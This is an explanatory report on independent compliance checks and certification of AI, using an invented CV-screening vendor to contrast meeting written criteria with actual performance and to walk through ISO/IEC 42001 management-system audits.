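# Independent compliance checks on AI: what they cover and what they leave out

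## What it means to have an outside body check compliance

In an independent compliance check, someone outside an organisation determines whether the organisation, or something it makes, meets written requirements set in advance. Such checks have a long history and are mostly routine. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives American examples: independent laboratories test children's products against safety rules, the Department of Agriculture inspects meat and poultry, and private certifiers certify efficient appliances for the Energy Star label.

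Legislators, standards organisations and some AI companies now apply the same methods to AI. A check may cover a company, the procedures its staff follow, or a single AI system. A pass means the checker found that the written requirements were met, within the limits of the check. Readers of a certificate can easily mistake this for a finding that the system does its job well, which is a separate matter.

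### Why anyone brings in an outsider

Pellworth is an invented company that sells software for screening job applications. An employer uploads the CVs for a vacancy, the software gives each a score from 0 to 100, and recruiters mostly read from the top of the list. Pellworth has sixty employees. It trained its model on CVs and past hiring decisions from a few large customers, and releases a new version every couple of months. One customer is a hospital group that receives thousands of applications a year.

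The hospital group sees little beyond the ranking. It can't see the training data or the tests Pellworth ran, and it rarely learns about the tool's worst mistakes because it never interviews the good candidates whom the tool ranked at the bottom. The candidates know even less, and some don't know that software scored them. Pellworth knows far more, but it wants to sell the tool, and the people who would report a fault are often the people who built it. Its account can be too favorable even if nobody lies, because its staff choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

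Companies do audit themselves, and some do it seriously. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports from the research literature that outsiders put little trust in internal audits, partly because companies carry them out in different ways and partly because they seldom share the results. The paper also finds that developers often treat documentation as optional and a drain on their time, so the records an outsider would want may not exist.

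Determined outsiders can sometimes check a system without the company's help. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias in its scores. They could do this because court records are public. Rejected job applications aren't public, so an outsider who wants to examine Pellworth will generally need the company's cooperation.

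### The parties and how they stand to each other

Somebody first has to write the criteria, the requirements against which the checker compares what it finds. The author may be a legislature, a standards organisation or the company itself. For Pellworth, suppose that an association of recruitment firms has written them. They require a vendor to compare the tool's scores for men and women before each release, to keep the results for three years, and to name a member of staff who answers applicants' complaints. (They set no limit on how large the difference in scores may be.)

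The association also sets the rules for the check, which makes it the "scheme owner" in the vocabulary of *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020). ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, publish this vocabulary jointly and confirmed it as current in 2025. A scheme owner can be a government, a trade association or even the checker.

A certification firm checks Pellworth, and an accreditation body examines the firm's competence. The hospital group relies on the result when it buys, and a regulator uses it to decide where to look first. The applicants also rely on it, though they had no say in the process.

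ISO/IEC classify checks by the checker's relationship to what is being checked. In a *first-party* check, Pellworth examines itself. If it hires a consultant to carry out an internal audit under its direction, the check is still first-party, and not independent, because Pellworth controls the work.

A *second-party* check comes from someone with a user interest, such as the hospital group sending its own analyst. ISO/IEC also put consumer-protection regulators in this class, though readers may think of regulators as neutral outsiders. *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2024), a guide to checking AI systems, extends the class to anyone affected by the system's use. On that reading, a group of rejected applicants who tested Pellworth's tool would be a second party.

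A *third party* is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object being assessed. Independence here means freedom from another's control or authority. ISO/IEC define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. A checker can be independent without being impartial, since the definition of a third party does not exclude a firm that depends on fees from the companies it checks.

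Carnahan and Phelps write that a first-party check, in which a supplier declares its own compliance, is generally enough where a failure would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where someone can remove faulty products from the market. A hiring tool fits the first and last conditions poorly, since withdrawing it does not help the applicants it has already rejected.

### The basic vocabulary

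A *standard* is a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (ISO/IEC definition, quoted by Carnahan and Phelps). One example, ISO/IEC 42001, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to run its AI work.

*Criteria* are what ISO/IEC call "specified requirements", meaning needs or expectations that somebody has stated. They appear in standards, laws, contracts and company policies, and can be as narrow as "keep the results for three years" or as broad as "safe to use".

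*Conformity assessment* is the general term for demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled. It covers everything the certification firm does at Pellworth, even when the result is a failure. ISO/IEC deliberately left "conformity" and "compliance" undefined. This report uses "compliance" to mean meeting the criteria, wherever they come from.

*Testing* means following a procedure to determine one or more characteristics of an object. A laboratory might run 5,000 pairs of CVs through Pellworth's tool, each pair identical except for the applicant's first name, and record the difference in scores. The result can be a number with no verdict on whether it is acceptable.

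*Inspection* is an examination to determine whether something meets detailed requirements or, based on the inspector's professional judgement, general ones. A specialist might go through Pellworth's training data and decide whether it adequately represents the occupations for which the company sells the tool. Two competent inspectors are more likely to disagree about that than about the laboratory's number.

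An *audit* is a process of gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far an organisation, process or product meets criteria set in advance. At Pellworth, the auditor reads a year of release records and interviews the engineers to establish whether someone compared the scores before each release. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely, for almost any outside investigation. Verma and colleagues call ProPublica's work on COMPAS an audit, although no law or standard had given the journalists criteria to apply.

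*Certification* is a third party's statement that the criteria are met, within a stated scope and period. The scope is the organisation, systems, criteria and evidence that the check covered. For example, a third party could issue a certificate for version 4.2 of Pellworth's tool. If Pellworth issued the statement itself, it would be a *declaration*.

*Accreditation* applies to the checker, not to Pellworth. An accreditation body attests that a certification firm, laboratory or inspection body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work, such as auditing AI management systems. Accreditation is not permanent. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, reports in *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* that a new edition of the requirements for inspection bodies came out in March 2026 and that accredited inspection bodies worldwide have three years to pass an assessment against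 it.

It is less clear whether a certifier must be accredited. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's accreditation body, states that only accredited third parties may certify. The definition in ISO/IEC 17000 requires only a third party, and the 2024 AI guide lists a certifier's own declaration as one way to demonstrate its competence, alongside accreditation and peer assessment. A buyer who sees the word "certified" should therefore find out whether anyone has checked the certifier, and for what kind of work.

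Each layer has its own rules, which CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, arranges in five levels. Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011. Firms that certify management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and also ISO/IEC 42006 if the management system concerns AI. The company being checked follows the criteria themselves. A certification firm can follow all of its own rules and still apply weak criteria to its client.

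An AI product also has several parts that a checker could examine. Kuch and Kirmes match each part to suitable activities, such as validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible.

| Object of the check | Suitable activities | At Pellworth |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Audit | Who approves a release, and on what records |
| Dataset | Inspection, testing | The CVs and hiring decisions behind the model |
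| Model | Inspection, testing, validation | The component that produces the scores |
| Software and hardware | Inspection, testing | The recruiters' screens and the servers |
| Whole AI system | Certification, with repeated checks afterwards | The tool as a customer receives it |

The lower rows are hard to fill. Kuch and Kirmes found no agreed measure or threshold for bias in a dataset or for the robustness of a model, and concluded that checkers have to assess complex models such as deep neural networks indirectly, through the organisation's management system and through monitoring. This is one reason so much AI checking focuses on organisations and their paperwork.

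### How a check runs

Compliance checks follow much the same sequence across industries. In ISO/IEC's draft guide to compliance-checking programs, *Conformity assessment* (2025), people choose what to check (selection), collect evidence (determination), reach a finding (review and decision) and issue a statement (attestation). Some programs also have them come back later (surveillance).

What a pass can mean depends mostly on the criteria and the object, which are chosen before the checker arrives. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not ensure electrical safety, however carefully the laboratory works. Pellworth's criteria have the same weakness if the worry is discrimination in general, since they cover sex but not age, disability or ethnicity.

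The object of the check needs to be defined with the same care. "Pellworth's tool" might mean the model, the model with its recruiters' screen, or the version the hospital group has adjusted to its own vacancies. The 2024 AI guide would have scheme owners identify the system, its intended use and the stages of its life that the check covers. That guide was still a draft in 2026, when ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026) was open for public comment until 3 November. BSI, the British standards body, has published a proposal for a further standard on how to describe an AI system as the object of a check, because the guide does not settle this.

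**Collecting evidence.** The certification firm plans its visit, decides what to sample, and then tests, inspects or audits. For example, it might ask for the score comparisons behind four of Pellworth's last ten releases. The scheme owner decides how much freedom the firm has. According to the 2025 ISO/IEC draft, loose rules let a scheme cover many kinds of product but allow two checkers to do quite different work under the same name, while very detailed rules produce consistent results but can make the scheme narrow and slow to improve.

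**Reaching a finding.** Somebody then reviews the evidence, checks that the firm collected enough of the right kind, and decides whether it shows that Pellworth meets the criteria. If the auditor finds that nobody ran the comparison for one of the four releases, that is a nonconformity. Schemes commonly grade nonconformities as minor, major or critical, and may require the company to find the cause and correct it by a deadline. If Pellworth does so, it can still receive its certificate.

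The certificate can cover the whole object even though the firm looked only at samples. The 2024 draft's suggested contents for an AI certificate include the exact identity of the system, the uses it is and is not intended for, the criteria with their publication dates, the expiry date and the checker's accreditation status. A logo on Pellworth's website shows almost none of this. ISO/IEC add that the assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

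A certificate reflects what was true at the time of the check, and Pellworth will release a new version within weeks. Some certificates expire. Others depend on compliance monitoring, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, in which the checker repeats some or all of the work at intervals or continuously to keep the certificate valid. In the 2025 draft, ISO/IEC advise scheme owners to choose enough monitoring to counteract incentives not to meet the criteria, without paying for assurance that nobody needs.

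Certification works less well for software that changes often. If Pellworth retrains its model in March, its January certificate may no longer apply to the product on sale. The 2024 draft of the AI guide includes the comment "Not sure how to tackle this" at the clause on updates and patches. It raises the possibility that the scheme owner should only have to state some rule of its own.

**Suspending and withdrawing.** If the firm returns and finds that Pellworth has stopped comparing scores, it can suspend the certificate (a temporary restriction on all or part of its scope) or withdraw it. Either step protects the hospital group only if the group hears about it. ISO/IEC therefore suggest that schemes include rules on public directories, on ending the use of the certificate in advertising, and on informing the market when a product no longer meets the criteria.

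## Meeting the criteria and performing well: two different findings

If the certification firm finds nothing wrong and Pellworth gets its certificate, the hospital group has good reason to believe that Pellworth compares scores, keeps records and answers complaints as the recruitment association requires. But the group wanted to know whether the tool puts suitable nurses near the top of the list, and the group can't conclude that from the certificate without several further assumptions.

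Writers on AI auditing often treat meeting the criteria and performing well as the same finding. Verma and colleagues, for example, list performance among the things AI audits aim to assess, and in the same chapter say that an audit typically assesses compliance with predefined standards. A single audit can fit both descriptions only if its standards include performance.

### Three questions about one tool

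*Compliance* means that Pellworth meets the written criteria. The auditor can determine this from release records and interviews, without judging how well the tool ranks people.

*Adequacy* means that the criteria, and the way Pellworth applies them, are good enough to control the risk. The recruitment association's criteria seem weak by this standard. They cover only sex, set no limit on the difference in scores, and don't require anyone to check whether the applicants at the bottom of the list were really unsuitable. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, make the same distinction for the safety policies that leading AI developers write for themselves. A compliance review establishes whether the company follows its policy, while an adequacy review examines whether the policy, as the company implements it, is enough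 to mitigate the risks.

*Performance* means whether the tool achieves a required result in use. Nobody can check this unless the required result has been stated. Suppose the hospital group decides that at least 80% of the applicants its senior nurses would judge suitable should appear in the top quarter of the list, because its recruiters rarely read further. A tool that reaches 85% performs acceptably, but one that reaches only 60% does not, however good the vendor's records are.

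A compliance check does not usually include a step for judging whether the requirements are adequate. ISO/IEC use "adequacy" at the review stage to mean the adequacy of the evidence, and the reviewer takes the requirements as given. Only the scheme owner can change weak requirements, and an owner such as an association of recruitment firms may be reluctant to impose stricter ones on its members' suppliers.

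### Monitoring and verification

To *verify* a claim is to confirm with objective evidence that it is true. ISO/IEC apply the term to claims about past events or results already obtained. To *monitor* is to check repeatedly. Either activity can concern compliance or performance, so the hospital group could ask for any of four things.

| | Verification: confirming a claim | Monitoring: checking repeatedly |
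|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The certification firm confirms from the records that Pellworth compared scores before it released version 4.2 | The firm returns every quarter and examines the comparison behind each new release |
| Performance | Senior nurses judge 400 past applications without seeing the scores, and an analyst confirms Pellworth's claim that at least 80% of the suitable ones were in the top quarter | Each month the hospital group interviews 20 applicants picked at random from the lower three quarters, and tracks how many are suitable |

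Checking compliance is much cheaper than checking performance because it uses records that Pellworth already keeps. Checking performance takes up nurses' time and requires someone to look again at applicants the tool has rejected. A vendor that offers "continuous monitoring" may therefore mean only the compliance checks in the upper right-hand cell. An auditor could do those checks every day and never observe whether the tool ranks applicants well.

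Verified performance is also limited, because it describes only the past. If the nurses' exercise gives a figure of 83%, that figure applies to 400 applications and one version of the software. A hospital that wants to rely on the tool next year needs some reason to expect the figure to hold, or a way to notice when it no longer does.

### When the findings come apart

Before releasing version 4.3, Pellworth compares scores and finds that women average nine points lower than equally qualified men. It files the result, releases the version, and has its complaints officer answer the complaints. Pellworth has met all the association's criteria, so an auditor would have no written rule to justify withholding the certificate.

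Stricter criteria, such as a limit on the difference between men's and women's scores, make a compliance check more adequate, but somebody still has to measure how well the system performs. A limit of two points would stop version 4.3. But version 4.4 might score men and women identically because it mostly rewards long CVs. It would then comply while ranking suitable applicants of both sexes badly.

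A tool can also perform well but fail the criteria. Tarn, an invented rival with two engineers, sells a tool that puts 88% of suitable applicants in the top quarter and treats men and women alike. The engineers test every release carefully, but they deleted last year's results to save space, so Tarn fails the three-year requirement. The hospital group would still do better with Tarn's tool than with Pellworth's for next month's vacancies.

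Tarn's failure is weak evidence of how it ranks today but better evidence of how it might rank next year. Without the old results, an outsider can't tell whether Tarn's good figures come from a dependable routine or a lucky run, and if one of the engineers leaves, the replacement will have nothing to compare a new release against. A buyer could sensibly choose Tarn and also insist that it start keeping records.

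The two findings overlap when the criteria are themselves performance thresholds. If the association adopted the hospital group's 80% rule, checking compliance would mean measuring performance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that under outcome-based rules, a regulator need only judge whether the outcome came about, and can apply the same test to human and machine decisions. The paper gives medical scan analysis as an activity for which regulators could set minimum standards this way. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, are otherwise sceptical of uniform tests for AI, but accept that an AI-assisted braking system could reasonably face the same performance test as any other brakes.

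Whether meeting a threshold shows good performance depends largely on what the threshold measures and who sets it. The measure may only be a proxy for the result people want. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, interprets the article to mean that the Act addresses performance indirectly, through proxy metrics, and doesn't explicitly require an AI agent to carry out its tasks as people would expect.

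Companies also tend to have a say in their own pass marks. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents on AI in public services and found that both sets cover testing but leave important choices of metric and acceptance threshold to providers and public bodies. One UK testing framework gives an illustrative threshold of more than 80% of sampled outputs being acceptable to reviewers. When a vendor picks both the metric and the threshold, a pass may mainly show that the vendor picked a threshold it could meet. If the hospital group sets the threshold for its own purposes and tests the tool on its own applications, a pass is close to a finding about performance.

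### From "it passed" to "it performs well"

Buyers infer performance from certificates all the time, and they aren't always wrong to. Written out in full, the inference needs five premises:

1. The finding is correct, so Pellworth really does meet the criteria.
2. Meeting the criteria predicts good performance.
3. The criteria omit nothing important.
4. The evidence behind the finding is representative of the tool in use.
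5. Nothing relevant has changed since the check.

The premises needn't hold perfectly, but doubts about them add up. If each of the five had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be only about 59%. If any failed, the tool might still perform well, but the certificate would no longer be a good reason to think so.

A compliance finding can be wrong, because auditors make mistakes and work largely from material the company gives them. Homewood and colleagues list inaccurate results, and the false sense of security they can create, among the challenges of outside reviews. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on the company's own information. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception,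 and Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

However, a check can be informative even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as compliant companies pass much more often than non-compliant ones. Better auditing can do more to secure this premise than any other, for instance by drawing larger samples or examining records the company didn't select.

Meeting the criteria is evidence of good performance only if the criteria predict it, and some plausible-looking criteria have little connection with the result. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a rule that forbids developers to use race as a variable. A developer can obey the rule while its model learns to discriminate using postcodes, which correlate with race. The rule may even hinder a developer who wants to find and correct the problem. Companies also learn what auditors look for, which is why Brundage and colleagues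 want audit criteria protected against gaming.

One argument for process criteria is that it is often easy to see how they would work. An engineer who has to compare men's and women's scores will see any gap and must then decide what to do about it, knowing that the comparison stays on file. There is some evidence that requiring people to look for problems leads them to act. A Massachusetts law required firms to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals, but did not require them to carry the plans out. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities said they had implemented at least some of the projects they had identified. The facilities were reporting on themselves, and "at least some" could mean very few, but the planning requirement seems to have led to some action.

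Criteria can predict performance well on average and still miss a rare, serious failure. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) trace the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, primarily to failures of integration, meaning the way parts and people work together. In their account, a change to how the control software fitted into the aircraft went out without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter the resulting errors. AI checkers seldom examine integration. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system. At Pellworth, the scores might be excellent while the recruiters' screen cuts off the list after fifty names.

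No list of criteria will ever be complete, so pointing out that something is missing proves little by itself. It is more useful to check whether the criteria cover the level at which a fault can arise. Davis and colleagues describe this practice in aerospace, where a fault that can arise only in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. A buyer can also draw only the conclusion the criteria support, and infer from Pellworth's certificate only that a gap between men and women is less likely to have gone unnoticed.

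**The evidence is representative.** An experiment in Yorke's study shows how much the choice of cases can matter. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight different set-ups, and Yorke compared its labels with those of human coders. The default set-up agreed with the coders on 69.6% of the questions. Yorke then dropped every question on which the eight set-ups disagreed, which left 908 of 1,199. Agreement rose to 79.0%, although no label had changed. If the pass mark were 75%, the classifier would pass only on the reduced set. The selection also changed the mix of topics, removing half of the questions about public lands.

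Yorke also ran the default set-up five times without changing anything, and 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once. Across the eight set-ups, accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received more than one label. If a hiring tool behaved like this, two versions with the same overall score could reject different people.

These figures come from one task and one ageing model, and other systems may well be more consistent. But the effect of leaving out disputed cases doesn't depend on the model's age. An auditor can guard against it by asking which cases the vendor excluded and how results vary between runs, both of which Yorke recommends that organisations report. An auditor can also avoid part of the problem by choosing the cases.

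Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the model, the surrounding software or the way people use it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding have explicit conditions of validity and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For Pellworth's tool, one condition might be that the hospital group uses it only for nurses, not for porters.

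Findings about process can stay true for longer than findings about performance. "Version 4.2 put 83% of suitable applicants in the top quarter" goes out of date when version 4.3 appears, but "Pellworth compares scores before every release" may stay true through ten versions, because it describes a habit of the company. Brundage and colleagues would therefore assess things that change slowly, such as governance, in depth but only periodically, review major changes when they occur, and monitor things that change quickly automatically.

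### A thousand tools

An invented example shows how much a pass can add to what we know about a tool's performance. Of 1,000 hiring tools, 800 comply with the criteria. The audit passes 95% of the compliant tools and, by mistake, 20% of the others. Among the compliant tools, 90% perform acceptably, as do 60% of the non-compliant ones, since many developers who keep poor records still write good software.

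| | Tools | Pass the audit | Perform acceptably | Pass and perform acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 800 | 760 | 720 | 684 |
| Non-compliant | 200 | 40 | 120 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 840 | 708 |

A buyer who picks a tool at random has an 84% chance of getting one that performs acceptably. Of the 800 tools that passed the audit, 708 (88.5%) perform acceptably, so choosing a tool that passed raises the chance by 4.5 percentage points. A failed audit is more informative, because 132 of the 200 tools that failed (66%) perform acceptably, which is 18 points below the overall rate.

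The audit's own accuracy contributes little to this modest gain. Of the tools that passed, 95% really do comply, so the chance that a passing tool performs acceptably is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.885.

With a perfect audit, the first factor becomes 1, the second term becomes 0, and the result is 90%. More careful auditing can't raise it further, because one in ten compliant tools performs badly. Of the 160 tools that perform badly, a perfect audit would only reduce the number holding a pass from 92 to 80.

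Better criteria would help the buyer more. Suppose the association rewrites them so that the same number of tools comply, but now 98% of the compliant tools and only 28% of the rest perform acceptably. The overall share of tools that perform acceptably is still 84%, but passing the same fallible audit now raises a tool's chance of being one of them to 94.5%. If compliant and non-compliant tools performed equally well, the buyer would learn nothing about performance from a pass, even if the auditors never made a mistake.

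These figures assume that the audit result depends only on compliance. Compliant tools have a 95% chance of passing and non-compliant tools a 20% chance, whether they perform well or badly. But real auditors may notice odd rankings while going through the release records, and then search harder for a nonconformity. In the extreme case, all 40 of the compliant tools they wrongly fail would be poor performers. Then 744 of the 800 passing tools, or 93%, would perform acceptably, which is better than the "perfect" audit. Poor performers can also be more likely to pass, if vendors with weak products spend more on preparing for the audit. To replace the invented figures with real ones, a buyer needs to know how often certified and uncertified tools perform acceptably, and outcome studies that measure this are hard to carry out.

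### Why regulators often settle for process criteria

Coglianese and Lazer give the standard defence of writing criteria about plans and records, which can seem odd when people care about performance. They write that a regulator can intervene at three stages of a firm's work. It can prescribe the equipment or steps the firm must use, which is called technology-based regulation. It can set a result the firm must achieve, which is called performance-based regulation. Or it can intervene earlier and make the firm analyse its own hazards and plan how to control them, often with duties to carry out the plan and keep records. They call this *management-based regulation*.

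The choice depends on what the regulator can find out at reasonable cost. A performance rule usually works best where the regulator can measure results cheaply, because firms can look for the least expensive way to comply. Where firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out a good method once and prescribe it to all of them. Management-based regulation is most useful when results are hard to measure and firms differ widely, because the firms then know far more than the regulator about what could go wrong, and the rule requires them to use that knowledge.

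Food safety is their main example. Inspectors can't see or smell bacteria, laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant, and every plant runs a little differently. In the 1990s American regulators therefore introduced a system called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Each firm has to identify the points in its process where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each, monitor the limits and correct any breach. The Department of Agriculture combined these process rules with performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. The tests covered too few samples to be sufficient alone, but they gave the regulator some evidence that didn't come from the firms' own plans.

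Hiring tools meet both conditions fairly well. The hospital group never learns how its rejected applicants would have performed, and a tool for ranking nurses shares little with one for ranking warehouse staff. Coglianese and Crum extend the argument to AI as a whole, and think it applies most clearly to general-purpose models, whose uses are too many and too varied for a uniform performance test. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that most human activities have no generally agreed performance metrics, and suggests that a workable standard would be for an AI system to do at least as well as a human in the same situation. The hospital group could try this by having recruiters rank a batch of applications themselves, though someone would still have to decide which applicants were suitable.

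The conditions that make performance hard to measure also make good management hard to recognise. A firm that wants to save money can leave hazards that are expensive to control out of its plan, especially those that only an insider would spot. Coglianese and Lazer describe how thinly HACCP was checked in its early years. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year and examined a single product line. In about half of the visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but most of them lacked the expertise to judge a plan. Its two largest inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the plans. In the meantime, inspectors could check that a plant followed its plan, but in many plants nobody from the government had assessed the plan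 itself.

Compliance with HACCP was poor, but food safety results improved. In 2000 and 2001 the department examined 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 of them, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Its sampling showed that *Salmonella* in meat and poultry had fallen by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, compared with the years before HACCP. Illness from seven bacteria that health authorities track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Even an incomplete hazard analysis may have made plants cleaner, or something else may have reduced contamination at the same time.

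Coglianese and Lazer can't say which, and they note that such before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. Massachusetts credited its planning law with part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions, for example, but many other New England states also did better than average without a comparable law. Coglianese and Crum cite later studies that link management-based rules to less toxic air pollution and less foodborne illness, but add that good results are never guaranteed. Process criteria may be the best instrument available where nobody can measure the result, but this is a weaker claim than saying that firms that meet them perform well.

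Someone still has to look for what the criteria missed. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), calls this kind of work *risk assurance*, in which someone investigates with an open mind how a system works and what harm it could do. It distinguishes this from *compliance assurance*, in which someone compares a system with existing standards. Certification and compliance audits are forms of compliance assurance. CDEI counts impact assessments, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and bias audits, such as sending in equally good CVs under a white British and a South Asian name, as risk assurance.

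The same technique can serve either kind of assurance. Sending in the paired CVs to see what happens is risk assurance, but if a standard prescribes the experiment and sets a maximum difference, it becomes compliance assurance. This distinction only partly matches the one between compliance and performance, since an open-ended investigation may reveal weak criteria, poor results or both. CDEI complained that people expect each kind of assurance to serve the other's purpose, for example when they discuss audits as though they could achieve the broader aims of an impact assessment.

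CDEI would have developers investigate their own systems first, and then have an outside body check that work against standards. It considers independent third parties essential for compliance assurance. For risk assurance, it thinks outsiders can contribute expertise or a different perspective, but that independence isn't strictly required. At Pellworth, an independent auditor would therefore check that the score comparisons are on file, but examining whether the tool is turning away good nurses could be left to the company's own staff.

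## What a certificate covers: the case of AI management systems

The recruitment association's certificate covers three narrow requirements. Suppose the hospital group asks for something broader, and Pellworth applies for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. ISO and IEC published it in late 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use AI products, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged.

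A certificate to this standard covers how a company manages its AI work. Individual products are certified separately, under their own rules. Documents that the company writes before the audit largely determine how much of its work the certificate covers and which requirements apply.

### What the company writes first

Pellworth first decides what its management system will cover. It has to consider its legal position, its contracts, the needs of the people its tools affect, and its own role, for example as a developer or user of AI. It records the result in a scope statement. The scope can be the whole company or one part of it. If it is only a part, "organization" in the standard means that part alone, and "top management" means whoever runs it.

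Pellworth also sells a newer tool that scores recorded video interviews. Pellworth hasn't written procedures for that tool yet, so it leaves the tool out of the scope.

Pellworth then carries out an *AI system impact assessment*, which works out what its CV tool could do to individuals, groups and society, both in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse. One entry might cover applicants who took a career break, and another recruiters who treat the score as final. Pellworth uses the results in its *risk assessment*, where it estimates the consequences and likelihood of each risk and compares them with its criteria for acceptable risk. It has to repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

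Pellworth sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Its management approves the plan for treating the risks and accepts whatever risk remains, although much of that risk falls on job applicants. The company also decides which outsiders, if any, may see the impact assessment.

Pellworth chooses *controls* to treat the risks. A control is a measure that maintains or modifies a risk. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them under nine headings, including data, suppliers and the life cycle of the AI system. Most require a company to define, document or assess something. For instance, Pellworth has to write down how it tests a new version and which criteria it applies, but no control in the annex sets a maximum error rate or a limit on bias.

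A company doesn't have to adopt all 38. It compares its own list of controls with Annex A to see whether it has forgotten anything necessary, adds others if it needs them, and records the outcome in a *statement of applicability*, which justifies including or excluding each control. A company may exclude a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it, or if no outside rule requires it. Part of Pellworth's statement might look like this:

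| Annex A control | Decision | What Pellworth writes |
|---|---|---|
| Assess impacts on individuals and groups | Include | We assess effects on applicants every year |
| Define verification and validation measures | Include | A new version must agree with customers' past hiring decisions at least 75% of the time |
| Record where data came from | Include | We log which customer supplied which CVs |
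| Check that suppliers fit our approach to responsible AI | Exclude | We build our own model and buy no AI components |

The second row shows how much the standard leaves open. Pellworth has defined a test and a pass mark, as the control requires. But if its customers' recruiters used to overlook good nurses who had taken career breaks, a new version can pass the test by overlooking them too.

Pellworth must also audit itself, have its top management review the system, and correct any faults it finds. An organisation can do all this without involving a certifier. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* the standard notes that the standard does not cover certification arrangements, and that organisations may adopt it only for internal use. "We follow ISO/IEC 42001" on a vendor's website may therefore be a first-party claim.

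### The audit and the years after it

Certifiers of all management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. Training slides from IAS, an American accreditation body, describe the sequence of certifiers' visits (*ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9*, 2021).

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, which might take place in September, the auditors read Pellworth's documents and find out whether the company is ready. They check that it has planned and carried out internal audits and management reviews, and they point out anything that could later count as a nonconformity. In stage 2, perhaps in November, they visit the office to see whether staff follow the documents and whether the system is effective. They interview people, watch them work and read records.

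If the auditors find a nonconformity, they record which requirement Pellworth failed to meet and the evidence. They are not allowed to suggest the cause or the solution, so Pellworth has to find both itself. Other people at the certification firm then review the file and decide whether to grant the certificate.

A *major* nonconformity affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015), several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can also add up to a major one. The firm must confirm that Pellworth has corrected any major nonconformity, and must repeat stage 2 if it can't do so within six months of the end of that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the firm only has to accept Pellworth's plan for correcting it. A company can therefore be certified while it is still correcting minor faults that the auditors know about.

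If the firm grants the certificate, it must return at least once each calendar year, the first time within twelve months of the decision, and carry out a recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. The yearly *surveillance* visits need not cover the whole system, but they always cover internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities, changes, and how Pellworth advertises its certificate. The firm can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint or a change. If Pellworth refuses a required visit, the firm must suspend the certificate.

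For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certification in November 2024 and reported a year later that it had completed its first surveillance audit "with no findings". That is a good result, but the audit may not have examined every part of the system.

The auditors assess whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal obligations, but IAS notes that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Pellworth could have a sound procedure for keeping up with discrimination law and pass the audit, yet still be breaking that law with version 4.2.

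### What certifiers need to know and may not do

The rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 are not specific to any subject, so an auditor who knows factories well could in principle satisfy them. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025).

Each auditor needs university-level education or its equivalent, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant audit training. Auditors must also have recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know every control in Annex A and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system.

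An auditor with a year of AI work can probably recognise a missing impact assessment but may not see that a bias test is badly designed, though the firm can bring in a technical expert for that. Few auditors have much experience with the standard itself yet. For two years after the year of publication, a prospective team leader can count three information security audits in place of three AI audits.

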